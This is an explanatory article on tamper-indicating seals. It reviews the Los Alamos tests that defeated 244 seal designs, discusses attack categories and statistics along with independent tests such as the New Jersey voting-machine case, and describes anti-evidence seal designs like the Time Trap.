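# Defeating tamper-indicating seals and tamper-evident hardware

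## What tamper-indicating seals do and what it means to defeat one

A tamper-indicating seal should leave lasting evidence when someone opens the container, door or instrument it closes, but it does not keep anyone out. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), the physicist Roger Johnston reports that his team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States nuclear weapons laboratory, studied 244 seal designs in detail and found a way to open and restore every one undetected. Of these designs, 46 were in use for monitoring nuclear material.

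People have worried about others tampering with their property for at least 7,000 years. From about 3500 BC, Mesopotamians rolled carved cylinders over the wet clay that sealed a jar. Opening the jar broke the pattern, which was hard to remake without the cylinder. Lead seals pressed around string came later, then wax. In the 1880s and 1890s, inventors patented cheap disposable seals for railway wagons, so that a clerk who found the seal intact could skip the inventory. Modern seals include plastic straps, wire loops, films that tear, adhesive tape, and battery-powered devices that send pulses of light round a loop of optical fibre to check that nobody has cut it. People use them on cargo containers, electricity meters, evidence bags, voting machines and drums of nuclear material. Johnston roughly estimated that people in the United States install or inspect well over 10 million seals a day,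 or more than 200 million counting the tamper-evident packaging on food and medicines.

### Locks, alarms, tags and seals

A tamper-indicating seal leaves evidence that someone has opened a container. The foil under the cap of a bottle of painkillers is one example. Anyone can tear it in a second without setting off an alarm, but the next person to unscrew the cap can see that it has been torn. A lock, by contrast, delays entry. The padlock on a garden shed won't stop a determined burglar, but it makes the job slower and riskier. An alarm reports entry as it happens, which helps only if someone can get there in time. A tag identifies a particular object, the way a licence plate identifies a car.

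Unlike a lock, a seal does nothing until someone inspects it, as Johnston and Garcia (2001) point out in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, and by then the intruder may be long gone. Users accept the delay because it is often enough to learn of a break-in afterwards, and because the alternatives cost more. A shipping container, for example, may travel for years before it returns to its owner. A guard force cannot follow it, and somebody would have to keep track of the keys to a good lock. A seal can be light, cheap and disposable, often needs no power, and comes off quickly in an emergency. Cargo companies also use "barrier seals", which combine a lock and a seal and can withstand hundreds or thousands of pounds of force.

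A seal also can reveal tampering only at the opening it closes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, defines a seal as a device that joins the movable parts of a container so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the container. The agency's glossary treats the container, the means of attaching the seal and the seal itself as one "sealing system", and an inspector has to examine all of it. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) notes that a seal over the hasp of a cabinet gives no sign that someone has drilled through the cabinet's wall. Detecting that requires a tamper-indicating enclosure, whose walls show or sense damage.

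If every seal of a given model were exactly alike, an intruder could cut one off, take what he wanted and fit a new one, and the inspector would find an intact seal. Each seal therefore needs a unique identifying feature, which Johnston and Garcia call a fingerprint. On a metal railway seal, it is an embossed serial number. The IAEA's non-electronic seals carry a number and unique patterns or markings in the body of the seal, while its electronic seals rely on cryptography to establish their identity. An inspector has to check both that the seal is intact and that it is the same seal as before, and a serial number is evidence that it is the same seal only to the extent that the number is hard to copy.

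Tags depend on tamper detection in much the same way. A tag is "lifted" when someone moves it to a different object without damaging it or being noticed, as when a thief unscrews a licence plate and puts it on another car. If a tag doesn't show that it has been lifted, it can't identify an object with certainty.

### Evident, resistant, responsive

Security engineers use three similar terms for different properties. A tamper-evident product leaves signs of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-resistant product makes interference difficult, slow or expensive, as a safe does. A tamper-responsive product detects interference and acts on it at once, usually by erasing secrets or disabling itself.

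One product can have all of these properties. FIPS 140-3, the United States government's standard for equipment that stores and uses encryption keys, combines them by level, according to an overview by the testing company atsec (2019). The lowest level requires only production-grade components. The next requires tamper evidence and an opaque covering. The level above that requires a strong enclosure or coating, and covers and doors that trigger a response when someone opens them. The top level requires a complete envelope that detects tampering and responds. As an example of a response, Thales' *Tamper Events*, a documentation page for the company's key-storage devices, states that opening the chassis halts the device and, if its owner has switched on the relevant policy, also decommissions it. This response doesn't depend on an inspector's visit, whereas tampering with a device that is only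 tamper-evident goes undetected until someone inspects it.

Seals are tamper-evident products, and Johnston objects to calling them "tamper-proof" or even "tamper-resistant". Many are easy to break, but their designers aim to make them hard to repair. A seal that nobody could disturb would be useless, since it could not retain evidence that somebody had tried. These terms also do some practical harm, because a manager who believes that a seal keeps people out has less reason to pay for the inspections it depends on.

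### What counts as a defeat

Johnston and Garcia define defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing the container, with the original seal or a counterfeit, without being detected. An attack is any sequence of actions intended to defeat a seal. A seal can only reveal that someone got in. Cutting it off and stealing the contents therefore does not defeat it, because the inspector will find the seal missing or broken.

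That reasoning holds only if the inspector expects to find a seal, and buyers of consumer products often don't. Johnston notes that the only notice of a seal is commonly on the seal itself, so if someone removes it cleanly, the buyer has no reason to think there ever was one. Pulling off a seal and throwing it away can therefore fool a shopper buying painkillers, though it would not fool a customs officer with a list of serial numbers.

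A defeat is thus always a defeat of some particular inspection. The Los Alamos team built this into its reporting and sorted defeats into four types by the most demanding inspection that the attacked seal would pass:

- Type 1: the usual or recommended inspection.
- Type 2: an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
- Type 3: a careful look at the inside and outside, after the inspector has opened the seal.
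- Type 4: analysis with the best forensic techniques available.

Testers can say that they know of no method that would expose a Type 4 attack, but they cannot prove that none exists. The boundaries between types are also blurred in practice, since an inspector will sometimes miss a crude attack and sometimes catch a subtle one. Johnston and Garcia therefore treat defeat as a matter of degree and probability, which a bare statement that somebody "defeated" a seal leaves out.

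Inspection is one stage of what Johnston and Garcia call the use protocol, the whole procedure for a seal from purchase, shipping and storage through installation and inspection to removal and disposal, including data handling and staff training. In their view a seal is no better than its use protocol. For example, an organisation that throws its used seals in an open bin gives counterfeiters a source of parts, however good the seal is. Poor protocols also make testing harder. In a vulnerability assessment, friendly testers look for defeats and demonstrate them. They need a definite procedure to defeat, and the Los Alamos team often found the procedure vague, inconsistent or unwritten. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, judged most seals of the time highly vulnerable to simple and rapid attacks, but thought that changing how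 people used seals could improve matters, as could changing the seals themselves.

An inspector can make two kinds of error. A false accept is passing a seal that someone has attacked, and a false reject is reporting an attack on a seal that nobody has tampered with. Seals get scratched and dented in ordinary handling, so the inspector has to decide, explicitly or not, how much damage is suspicious. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false rejects, and a higher one does the reverse. Better seals and better training can reduce both errors.

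False rejects matter more than they may seem to, because attacks are rare. Suppose an intruder has attacked one of 1,000 seals. An inspector who wrongly flags 2 per cent of untouched seals will report about 20 false attacks and at most one real one, and his supervisors will soon stop taking the reports seriously. Johnston and Garcia consider the two errors about equally undesirable in most applications, except when goods are cheap enough to discard on suspicion or a laboratory can reliably settle the question afterwards. The IAEA has a similar partial remedy. Because a broken seal does not by itself mean that material is missing, the agency verifies the material to resolve the doubt.

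### The thief and the host

How good a seal has to be depends heavily on who might attack it. The most familiar attacker is an outsider, such as a thief or a smuggler. A thief on a railway siding has little time and modest tools, and he risks prison. He may not need to defeat the seal if he can get far away before anyone checks it. A smuggler who hides drugs in somebody else's container has to leave the seal looking untouched, because his plan fails if anyone discovers the tampering before he collects them.

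In treaty monitoring, the inspector's suspect is the host, the party that owns or controls the sealed equipment. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) compares a state guarding its own nuclear material against thieves with an international agency checking that the state keeps its promises, and finds the two situations close to opposite. The host owns the material, the building and the walls that hold the inspectors' cameras. Its staff have long unsupervised access to most of the site, including the monitoring equipment. It can draw on a nation's scientists and intelligence services, which Johnston and Maerli estimate give it a million to a billion times the people and money available to an individual or a small group. It may insist on understanding any device before allowing it on site. Sometimes the host's own employees must attach the seals while inspectors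 watch, because secrecy rules forbid foreigners to handle the containers.

Speed matters a great deal to a thief beside a lorry, but hardly at all to a host who has months between inspections and can practise, fail and start again on another copy of the seal. Evidence of cheating may surface only months later, and a long analysis follows before anyone acts on it. Employees who tamper on their government's orders need not fear its police, and when Johnston and Maerli wrote, the government faced no fixed penalty either.

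The host's one disadvantage is that it cannot disappear. If a seal is found cut in a locked store that only the host can enter, the host is the obvious suspect, so a host that wants to keep looking compliant must defeat the seal undetected or at least make the damage look like a plausible accident. Johnston and Maerli also observe that accusing a state has political consequences, which raises the standard of evidence that inspectors must meet. A host can exploit this higher standard, because it may be enough to make the seal look ambiguous.

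### Recording a breach instead of preventing it

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) discusses the general idea behind seals as a design principle for secure computers. Under this principle, borrowed from physical security and called "compromise recording", a mechanism that reliably records a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate one that prevents it. The paper gives the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A burglar can easily get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will see the damage. If the papers contain a tactical plan, the owner can then draw up a different one, which makes the stolen copy worthless.

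Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the principle carried over to computers, where an intruder usually breaks nothing physical and a clever one can undo the logical damage and alter the records of the intrusion. The idea has since gained more acceptance in practice. Smith (2012), reviewing the 1975 principles, described event logging and auditing as an essential feature of every secure system.

Saltzer and Schroeder largely assumed that physical objects would meet the principle's first requirement, writing that the cabinet "will inevitably be damaged". The Los Alamos results are evidence against this. When an attack did leave marks, the testers could hide or repair them, or replace the seal with an unmarked one, much as an intruder might edit a log. (Some newer designs erase a stored secret on entry, so there is no alarm record for an intruder to remove.) The principle also requires that the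 owner can still act usefully on the news, which no improvement to the seal can ensure. A general can change a plan and a shopper can throw away a bottle, but if an inspector learns in spring that plutonium left a store the previous autumn, he can complain, yet the plutonium may already be in a weapon.

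## The Los Alamos tests of 244 seals

Most of the evidence that people can open seals and restore them unnoticed comes from one group, the Vulnerability Assessment Team that Johnston led at Los Alamos from 1992. *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) lists among the team's members an artist, a former car-body repairman, an industrial psychologist, physicists, technicians and students with security clearances. Between 1996 and 2006 the team published three sets of results, each covering more designs than the one before. It defeated every design in all three sets.

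### From 94 designs to 244

*Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) reported 132 defeats of 94 seal designs, one to three for each. It extended *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995), a study of 79 seals without electronics. Of the 94 designs, 28 were adhesive tapes and 18 were metal cables. Most of the others were plastic seals, metal ribbons, bolts and wire loops, and only three were electronic. The defeats took between three seconds and 125 minutes. Everything needed for a single attack, including any work by a commercial machine shop, cost between 15 cents and $750.

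By 2002 the team had reached 198 designs and 289 defeats. The figure of 198 is almost certainly a running total, although the abstract of *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) describes these seals as "additional" to those already reported. The slides for a conference talk, *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003), also give 198 as the number studied. Adding 198 to the 94 already reported would make 292, which is more than the team said it had studied in detail four years later.

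*New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (Johnston, 2006), a short article for a newsletter on protecting utility companies' revenue, gives the final count of 244 designs and 393 attacks. The most expensive seal cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. The team had also looked at about 200 other designs in less detail, with broadly similar results.

| | 1996 | 2002 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 94 | 198 | 244 |
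| Attacks demonstrated | 132 | 289 | 393 |
| Times and costs cover | all attacks | all attacks | fastest attack on each seal |
| Mean attack time | 4.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Median attack time | not given | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $126 | $78 |
| Median cost of tools and supplies | not given | $8 | $5 |
| Correlation of seal price with attack time | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

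The team calculated the mean time differently in 2006, so the drop from 3.9 minutes to 1.4 does not show that seals got worse or that the team got faster. In the first two rounds, the team averaged every attack it had demonstrated, including slow attacks on seals that it could also defeat quickly. In 2006 it counted only the fastest attack on each seal, which is a sensible measure of what a hurried thief could do.

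### How the team ran the tests

The times are for one well-practised person working alone. A helper would have shortened some attacks and got in the way of others. The team limited itself to low-tech methods, which it defined in 1996 as those using fairly cheap tools and supplies that the public can readily buy. An attacker could use an ordinary machine shop and any information the manufacturer would give to anyone who asked. Some attacks took a lot of practice, or the manual skill of an average artist or craftsman, but many needed neither. One person could carry everything needed, in some cases in a trouser pocket.

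The team could have used a weapons laboratory's much better equipment, but Johnston wrote in 2006 that they had not yet seen a seal that required it, even among those used for nuclear material.

The team counted a seal as defeated when an attack reliably fooled the inspection that the seal's users carried out. If the team had no particular user in mind, it followed the manufacturer's recommended procedure or, if there was none, devised one that it considered typical for that kind of seal. This is a fair way to test seals as people use them, but some of the failures are due to the inspection rather than the seal. If inspectors only read the serial number, for example, a crude copy with the right number will pass.

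Johnston and Garcia rated the defeats on a four-level scale, which they credit in part to Johnston's *Effective Vulnerability Assessment of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (1997). They rated about 15 per cent of the 289 defeats, or roughly 43, as Type 4, because they could not identify any method or technology that would reveal the attack. For the other 85 per cent, they knew of an examination that would work, though few users would carry it out.

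I would put less weight on the 15 per cent than on the team's other figures.

The testers were experts in attacking seals, not in forensic analysis, and they do not report sending the attacked seals to a forensic laboratory. They also do not break down the remaining defeats. The published totals count all defeats equally, although an attack that goes unnoticed in a quick look from outside is a much smaller problem than one that goes undetected even when the seal is taken apart.

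### Attack times and what they leave out

The fastest attack on each of the 244 seals took a mean of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds. Tools and supplies cost a mean of $78 and a median of $5. An attacker can reuse most of them, so attacking a second seal of the same design cost an average of 62 cents. Devising the attack took a mean of 2.3 hours and a median of 12 minutes. According to Johnston, one person could defeat most of the designs within about two minutes and all of them within about 30.

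The means are so far above the medians because a few attacks were much slower or more expensive than the rest. Suppose nine attacks take 40 seconds each and a tenth takes eight minutes. The median is 40 seconds, but the mean is 1.4 minutes. The 2002 data had a very long tail of such attacks, with tools costing from two cents to $3,000 and attacks taking from five seconds to ten days to devise.

The median is therefore the better guide to a typical seal. A buyer would care more about the seals that took longest to defeat, since those may be the ones worth buying, but the published summaries don't identify them.

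A note to the slides of Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, defines "attack time" as only the time spent at the container. An attacker who spends a weekend at home making a counterfeit and 30 seconds fitting it has an attack time of 30 seconds. Practice doesn't count either, and Johnston wrote that becoming proficient at an attack often took much longer than thinking of it. Johnston and Garcia recommend that any report on a seal's weaknesses give the time needed to practise each attack and to prepare for it off site, but the 2006 summaries give neither.

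The time an attacker spends at the container matters mainly for a thief, since a host is rarely in a hurry. To judge whether a seal would stop a host, one would want to know how often each attack goes undetected, and under how close an inspection. The Los Alamos papers contain much less information about that than about time.

A newcomer would take longer to devise an attack than the 12-minute median suggests. By 2006 the team had been studying seals for about 15 years, and could probably adapt a trick quickly from one plastic strap to the next. But the team had limited time and money, and Johnston and Garcia point out that assessors never know whether they have found the best attack. A faster one may exist for any of the 244 designs.

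### Expensive seals were hardly slower to defeat

Across the 393 attacks, the correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.10, which means price accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in attack time. On the fitted line, each extra dollar per seal added about 0.3 seconds, so a seal that cost $100 more would take about half a minute longer to defeat.

Sophistication did not help much more. When Johnston compared attack time with the level of technology in the seal, the correlation was 0.19.

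These statistics have some weaknesses. When prices differ by a factor of 10,000, a few very expensive seals can largely determine the slope of a straight line, and a pattern among the cheap ones may not show up. Johnston and Garcia checked part of this in 1996 and found that among seals costing less than a dollar, the more expensive ones took no longer to defeat on average. The calculation also treats several attacks on one seal as separate observations. The sample included few electronic seals, at least in the earlier rounds. Only six of the 198 designs in the 2002 set used electricity.

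More expensive seals tended to cost somewhat more to defeat. In the 1996 data, the correlation between a seal's price and the cost of defeating it was 0.31, and each extra dollar in price was associated with about 50 cents more in attack costs. The extra dollar is still poor value for the buyer, who pays it for every seal, while the attacker pays for most of the tools only once.

Some designs in the 2002 set were far harder to defeat than others. Attack times ranged from three seconds to two hours, but a buyer couldn't tell from the price which seals would take longer to defeat.

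### How the team knew that an attack worked

The newsletter article also sets out what kind of proof the team had for each of the 393 attacks:

| Proof that the attack worked | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Blind or double-blind tests with the seal's actual users or inspectors | 7% |
| Less formal tests, in which they examined attacked seals and could not detect the attack | 7% |
| The team demonstrated the attack, and users or inspectors agreed that it was viable | 22% |
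| The team explained the attack, and that convinced the users | 30% |
| The team's own judgement, with no user or application to test against | 34% |

In only about 55 of the attacks, or 14 per cent, someone outside the team examined attacked seals and failed to spot the tampering. Even if each of those attacks was on a different design, they would cover less than a quarter of the 244. The formal blind tests could cover at most 28 designs, or about 11 per cent. For nearly two thirds of the attacks, the proof was either an explanation or the team's own opinion. Johnston's better-known magazine article on the 244 seals omits this breakdown.

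The tests were missing largely because of a lack of funding. Johnston describes a 12-step process for assessing a seal, whose last four steps are to perfect the attacks, demonstrate them, test them rigorously and test the countermeasures rigorously. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for these steps, which are slow, expensive and hard to make realistic. He adds that they make security managers uncomfortable by showing vividly that the weaknesses exist.

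Johnston argues that an attack that is simple, quick and cheap probably doesn't need an extremely realistic test, whereas one that takes a lot of skill or time does. This seems reasonable up to a point. A blind test would add little if someone can open a seal in ten seconds and leave no mark. The users' agreement that an attack would work is also some evidence, because a manager who has chosen a seal has good reason to look for a flaw in the attack. But a user who agrees is predicting that inspectors would miss the attack, and it's easy to underestimate inspectors just after watching a skilled demonstration.

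The blind tests that did take place may have been harder for the attacker than real inspections. According to Johnston and Garcia, managers often sent their best inspectors, who knew they were in an experiment, were unusually alert, and often departed from their normal procedures. Attacks that got past them would probably also get past a tired inspector.

The summaries' lack of detection rates is a more serious gap. Johnston and Garcia insist that defeat is a matter of probability, yet the 2006 articles do not report how many inspectors took part, how many seals they examined or how often they were right. "Reliably fooled" could describe either an attack that inspectors never noticed or one they caught one time in ten. This difference matters for a treaty because a host that has to defeat 50 seals at a 10 per cent risk each will almost certainly get caught.

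### Selection, secrecy and age

According to the team's slides, more than 5,000 commercial seals are on the market, so the 244 designs tested are less than 5 per cent of them. The team did not explain in its 1996 and 2006 papers how it chose the seals. If the 244 had been a random sample, the defeat of every one would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that no more than about 1 per cent of all designs could resist this kind of attack. But the team worked for sponsors who had their own seals and concerns, and about half of the 244 designs were in use for critical applications. This could bias the sample in either direction, because sponsors may have sent seals they already doubted or seals good enough to be trusted with something important.

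The 100 per cent failure rate may also partly reflect how the team counted seals. The 2003 slides mention four electronic seals, not included in the 198, for which the team had tentatively identified attacks but not yet demonstrated them. If the team counted seals only after defeating them, the total could not include any it had failed to defeat. Johnston also thinks an assessment that finds no weakness is worthless and should be repeated, so the team would presumably have kept testing such a seal. The short times and low costs are therefore more informative than the failure rate, since a determined team can eventually defeat almost any seal, but usually not with $5 worth of supplies.

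The team also had a stake in the results. By 2006 it had built nearly two dozen prototypes of its own alternative to conventional seals, and Johnston promoted them in the same articles that reported the failures. He was open about this, and manufacturers who test their own seals have a stronger incentive to find that they work, but the team's stake is still a reason to want independent confirmation.

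Outsiders can't easily confirm the results, because the team withheld the details. In *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1997), the laboratory announced that the researchers would not single out commercial products or freely hand out instructions for defeating them, though they invited users and manufacturers to get in touch. This was responsible, since many of the seals were in use at the time. As a result, however, a reader cannot look up a particular seal, repeat the attack on it or check whether the manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

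The team's papers also differ on small points. The newsletter gives a median cost of nine cents for repeating an attack and up to eight attacks per seal, while the magazine article from the same year gives five cents and up to six attacks. They differ slightly on how many attacks have only difficult countermeasures. The differences don't affect the main findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the summaries very closely against the data.

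The data are also old. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) presented the same 244 seals, 393 attacks and average times four years later, when the team was at Argonne National Laboratory. The newest seals in the set are therefore about 20 years old, and the 79 from the first study are more than 30. Many basic types, such as plastic straps, wire loops and adhesive tape, are still common. Electronic seals have had time to change since the tests, and the set included few of them.

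### Tests by other people

Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, provided a partly independent check before the first of the three rounds. It evaluated seals for the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, and Horton and Waddoups (1993) published the results in *Tamper-Indicating Devices and Safeguards Seals Evaluation Test Report*. Most of their tests measured durability by peeling the seals, dropping them, soaking them in solvents, and repeatedly heating and cooling them. Colleagues also attacked the seals, but Horton and Waddoups considered those results too sensitive to include and published only rankings for tamper resistance.

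The rankings are consistent with the Los Alamos finding on price. Among the adhesive seals, those made of mylar, a tough plastic film, were generally the most expensive and ranked last for tamper resistance, partly because fragile materials tear when someone interferes with them and mylar is tough. Among the four loop seals, a 59-cent cable lock ranked first and a $3.11 padlock third, but the cheapest, at 11 cents, ranked last.

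Sandia's report is more favourable on whether seals can be defeated. Horton and Waddoups found that none of the three types of adhesive seal could be defeated under a two-person rule, which requires at least two people to be present in the vault and watch each other. This doesn't really contradict Los Alamos, where the attacker worked alone and unobserved, but it does show how much the surroundings matter. The rule would force a lone thief on the staff to attack the seal in front of a colleague, but a host could order both of them to do it.

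The clearest independent test came from a lawsuit over voting machines in New Jersey. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton, had cited the 1996 Los Alamos results in an expert report to argue that seals would not make the machines secure. The state responded by adding tape, a wire seal and a screw cap alongside the existing plastic strap for the November 2008 election. Appel had never tried to defeat a seal. He recounts in *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, that he bought the same seals with a credit card, most for about 50 cents each or somewhat more. He worked on them in his basement and could defeat all of them after about a day.

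A day for four kinds of seal is much slower than the Los Alamos median of 12 minutes, as expected of a beginner, but it is still a short time. Appel was not a neutral party, and his post does not describe a blind test. But he got the same result starting from published claims, without the team's secret methods, which is good evidence that the original attacks didn't depend on rare talent. His later journal article, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (2011), concludes that seals are usually easy to defeat given how people typically make and use them.

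Johnston then joined the case as an expert, unpaid and in a private capacity. According to Princeton CITP's *What an expert on seals has to say*, his team had much slicker attacks on some of the same seals, but he again declined to describe the attacks in detail. His argument that a seal is no better than the procedures around it impressed the judge, and those procedures featured prominently in the court's remedy.

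Hobbyists have also tested seals. In 2013, teams at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, competed to open a sealed package, replace the object inside and restore the seals. They had less than ten hours, according to the announcement, *Tamper Evident Contest*. Three judges scored each seal on a scale adapted from the Los Alamos one (stits, *Defcon 21 Tamper Evident Contest Results*). A seal scored zero if it was obviously broken, one if it looked intact at arm's length, and four, the top score, if only photographs could convince the judges that anyone had touched it. The organiser reported that the teams had found a few new defeats.

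The contest was in one respect a stricter test than an ordinary inspection, because the judges knew that the teams had been attacking the seals. The scoring also recorded failures, which the Los Alamos summaries leave out. But the scores depend on the teams' skill, so they don't measure what proportion of designs a competent attacker would defeat.

Such contests continue at SAINTCON, another hacker conference, whose *Tamper Evident Contest* has a beginners' section for lifting seals and stickers without leaving residue and an advanced section with nested packages. But no laboratory appears to have published a comparable survey since 2020, and nobody outside the Los Alamos team has reproduced its attack times across a wide range of designs. The independent tests support the team's conclusion that ordinary, inexpensive seals are easy to defeat under ordinary inspection. They offer much less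 support for extending that conclusion to every seal, and they barely cover electronic seals.

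## How seals fail, and designs that erase a secret instead of storing an alarm

A tamper-indicating seal has to detect entry, keep the evidence until the inspection, be identifiable as the original seal, and deliver the evidence to an inspector. An intruder can defeat it by making any one of these steps fail. When someone forces a wire-loop seal, the wire or the body breaks and stays broken. An embossed number identifies the seal, and the inspector examines it and writes a report. In a fibre-optic seal, the loss of a light pulse reveals a cut, a memory chip stores the alarm, and an electronic reader displays it.

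Johnston counts at least 105 general ways to defeat a seal and sorts most of them into ten categories according to what the intruder does. Arranged by the step that fails, the main ones look like this:

| Attack | What happens | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | The intruder opens the seal without damaging it | Sensing |
| Sabotaged sealing | An insider fits the wrong seal, or seals a door that is not shut | Sensing |
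| Unsealing | The intruder damages the seal, then hides or repairs the damage | Keeping the evidence |
| Counterfeiting | The intruder fits a copy made outside the factory | Proving identity |
| Replicating | The intruder fits a duplicate made inside the factory | Proving identity |
| Altering data | Someone changes the serial number or the inspection report | Proving identity or delivery |
| Exploiting errors | The intruder provokes or waits for a mistake in the seal programme | Usually delivery |
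| Back door | Someone puts a flaw in the seal before its use | Any |
| Electronic attack | Someone interferes with sensors, software, stored data or the reader | Any |

An intruder who replaces a broken seal with a copy takes away the original, which is the evidence of tampering. A duplicate from the factory is especially hard to detect because it is physically genuine. Closer inspection won't expose it unless each seal has a feature that even the factory cannot reproduce.

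A cruder copy only has to pass the comparison the inspector makes. The Los Alamos team's forgeries of ancient clay seal impressions were 7.5 to 9.5 per cent too small on average, because the casts shrank as they dried. Anyone could see the difference by comparing a forgery with a genuine impression, but according to Johnston, modern inspectors rarely have a genuine seal to hand.

About 60 per cent of the team's attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often involved changing how people install and inspect seals than changing the seals. Another 27 to 30 per cent had countermeasures that were feasible but harder, and the remaining 10 to 13 per cent had no practical countermeasure; the figures vary between the team's articles. The cheap countermeasures require inspectors trained in the likely attacks on their particular seal, but the team found that few users would pay for the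 training.

### Why the stored alarm is so exposed

According to Johnston, a seal's weakest step is usually keeping the evidence of tampering. Many seals sense a forced opening well, since plastic tears and metal bends, but they store the evidence on the container, where the intruder can reach it. A burglar alarm sends its signal away within seconds, and the burglar can't call it back. With a seal, the intruder can hide a scratch, clear a memory or swap the whole seal, and he often has until the next inspection to do it.

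Johnston set out the argument more fully in a 2005 paper, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) reprints with a description of four prototypes. He wrote that few attacks are as easy, or as likely to go unnoticed, as hiding or erasing the alarm. This is a judgement from experience. The team's summaries of its 393 attacks don't count them by category, so outsiders can't check how many exploited the stored alarm. Johnston also says that picking works on a surprising number of seals. Because a picked seal has no alarm to store, his diagnosis fits only seals that break when someone opens them.

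Storing the alarm in a chip instead of a strip of plastic does not necessarily make it safer. An electronic seal also has a sensor, a battery, software, a display and often a radio link and a separate reader, and an intruder can attack any of them. He might erase the memory, or leave it alone and interfere with what the display shows. He can also open the seal's body. Inspectors add to the problem when they trust the reader over visible damage.

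Encryption protects a message on its way from the seal to the inspector, but an intruder with physical access to the seal may be able to read the message before it is encrypted, or read the key. Johnston also opposed having seals run frequent checks on their own components, because the checks complicate the device and may create new weaknesses.

Los Alamos National Laboratory states that adding radio-frequency identification tags or contact memory buttons, two kinds of electronic label, makes a seal less secure. Warner and Johnston (2006), in *Limitations & Vulnerabilities of RFID and Contact Memory Devices*, blame a confusion between inventory and security. An inventory system helps a warehouse count and find its boxes, but it need not cope with someone who wants an opened box to look unopened. The team had tested few electronic seals, so its reasoning about the extra parts is stronger evidence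 than its statistics.

### Storing a secret that entry destroys

Johnston's solution is to reverse what the seal stores. A conventional seal starts out blank and acquires a mark when someone opens it. An anti-evidence seal starts out with a secret and loses it. In outline, it works like this:

1. At installation, the seal or its reader generates a random number, and the owner records it.
2. The seal holds the number while its sensors watch for entry.
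3. If a sensor detects entry, the seal erases the number. The prototypes did this in a few microseconds.
4. At inspection, the seal has to produce the number. If the number is missing or wrong, the inspector concludes that someone has been inside.

An intruder who opens the seal has no stored alarm to remove. To hide the intrusion, he would have to restore a number that the seal has erased, and even a perfect copy of the hardware is useless to him without that number. The design therefore helps preserve the evidence of tampering and makes the seal harder to counterfeit.

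A seal that erases a secret number when opened also makes it harder to fake an inspection. Inspecting seals is dull work, and some inspectors report checks they never made, which the team calls "gundecking", after an old naval term for shirking. Headquarters can withhold the secret number and require the inspector to report it, which he can do only by checking the seal. With an ordinary seal, reporting the serial number proves only that he read it. He can report the secret number over an unsecured telephone line because the owner changes it for every use.

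An intruder might read the seal's number before breaking in, so several of the prototypes require a password. The cheapest, the Blinking Lights Seal, had five buttons, five lights and about $5 worth of parts. A wrong password makes it erase the secret and flash two false digits, which the intruder can't tell from the real ones. In the Talking Truck Cargo Seal, a unit inside the lorry communicates by radio with a handheld reader outside. The reader plays one of 135 spoken slogans of a fictitious haulage company, such as "Safety always comes first!" If the inspector hears the slogan chosen for that shipment, nobody has opened the lorry. The inventors wanted a spoken answer partly to keep inspectors involved, because they thought automated readers distracted inspectors.

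### The Time Trap

The Time Trap needs no password, because an intruder has to open the container before the inspector does. The seal sits inside the container and has a clock, a secret key and a blank display. When anyone opens the container, the seal shows the time of opening and a short code calculated from that time and the key, and then erases the key. The inspector checks that the time is correct and that the code matches that time.

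Johnston illustrates the calculation with a key of 97,216 and an opening at 10:30:

- Write the time as 1,030 and divide the key by it: 97,216 ÷ 1,030 = 94.384.
- Drop the fraction, which leaves 94.
- Subtract 26 until the result is no more than 26: 68, then 42, then 16.
- The 16th letter of the alphabet is P, so the display shows 10:30 and P.

Suppose the inspector arrives at 14:45. If nobody has opened the container, the same calculation gives 67, then 41, then 15, and the display shows 14:45 and O. If an intruder opened it at 10:30, the display stopped at 10:30 and P. He may be able to build a replica that shows 14:45, but without the key he can't work out the matching letter.

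This arithmetic is far too simple for a real seal. With that key, the letter stays P from 10:24 to 10:34 and then changes to O, so an intruder who saw one code could easily predict the next few. The prototype computed a new code every minute using a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse. The prototype erased parts of the program as well as the key.

### The chance of guessing the secret

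An intruder who has lost the secret can still guess it, and he gets one try. A byte has 256 possible values. A two-byte secret therefore has 256 × 256 = 65,536 possible values, and a four-byte secret has about 4.3 billion. The prototypes gave him better odds than that:

| Design | What the intruder must guess | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two-byte secret | One number | 1 in 65,536 |
| Four-byte secret | One number | 1 in 4.3 billion |
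| Time Trap prototype | Two letters, each from a set of 13 | 1 in 169 |
| Blinking Lights Seal | Two digits, each from 1 to 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Talking Truck, slogans | One of 135 slogans | 1 in 135 |
| Talking Truck, foods | Three foods in order, each from 256 | About 1 in 17 million |

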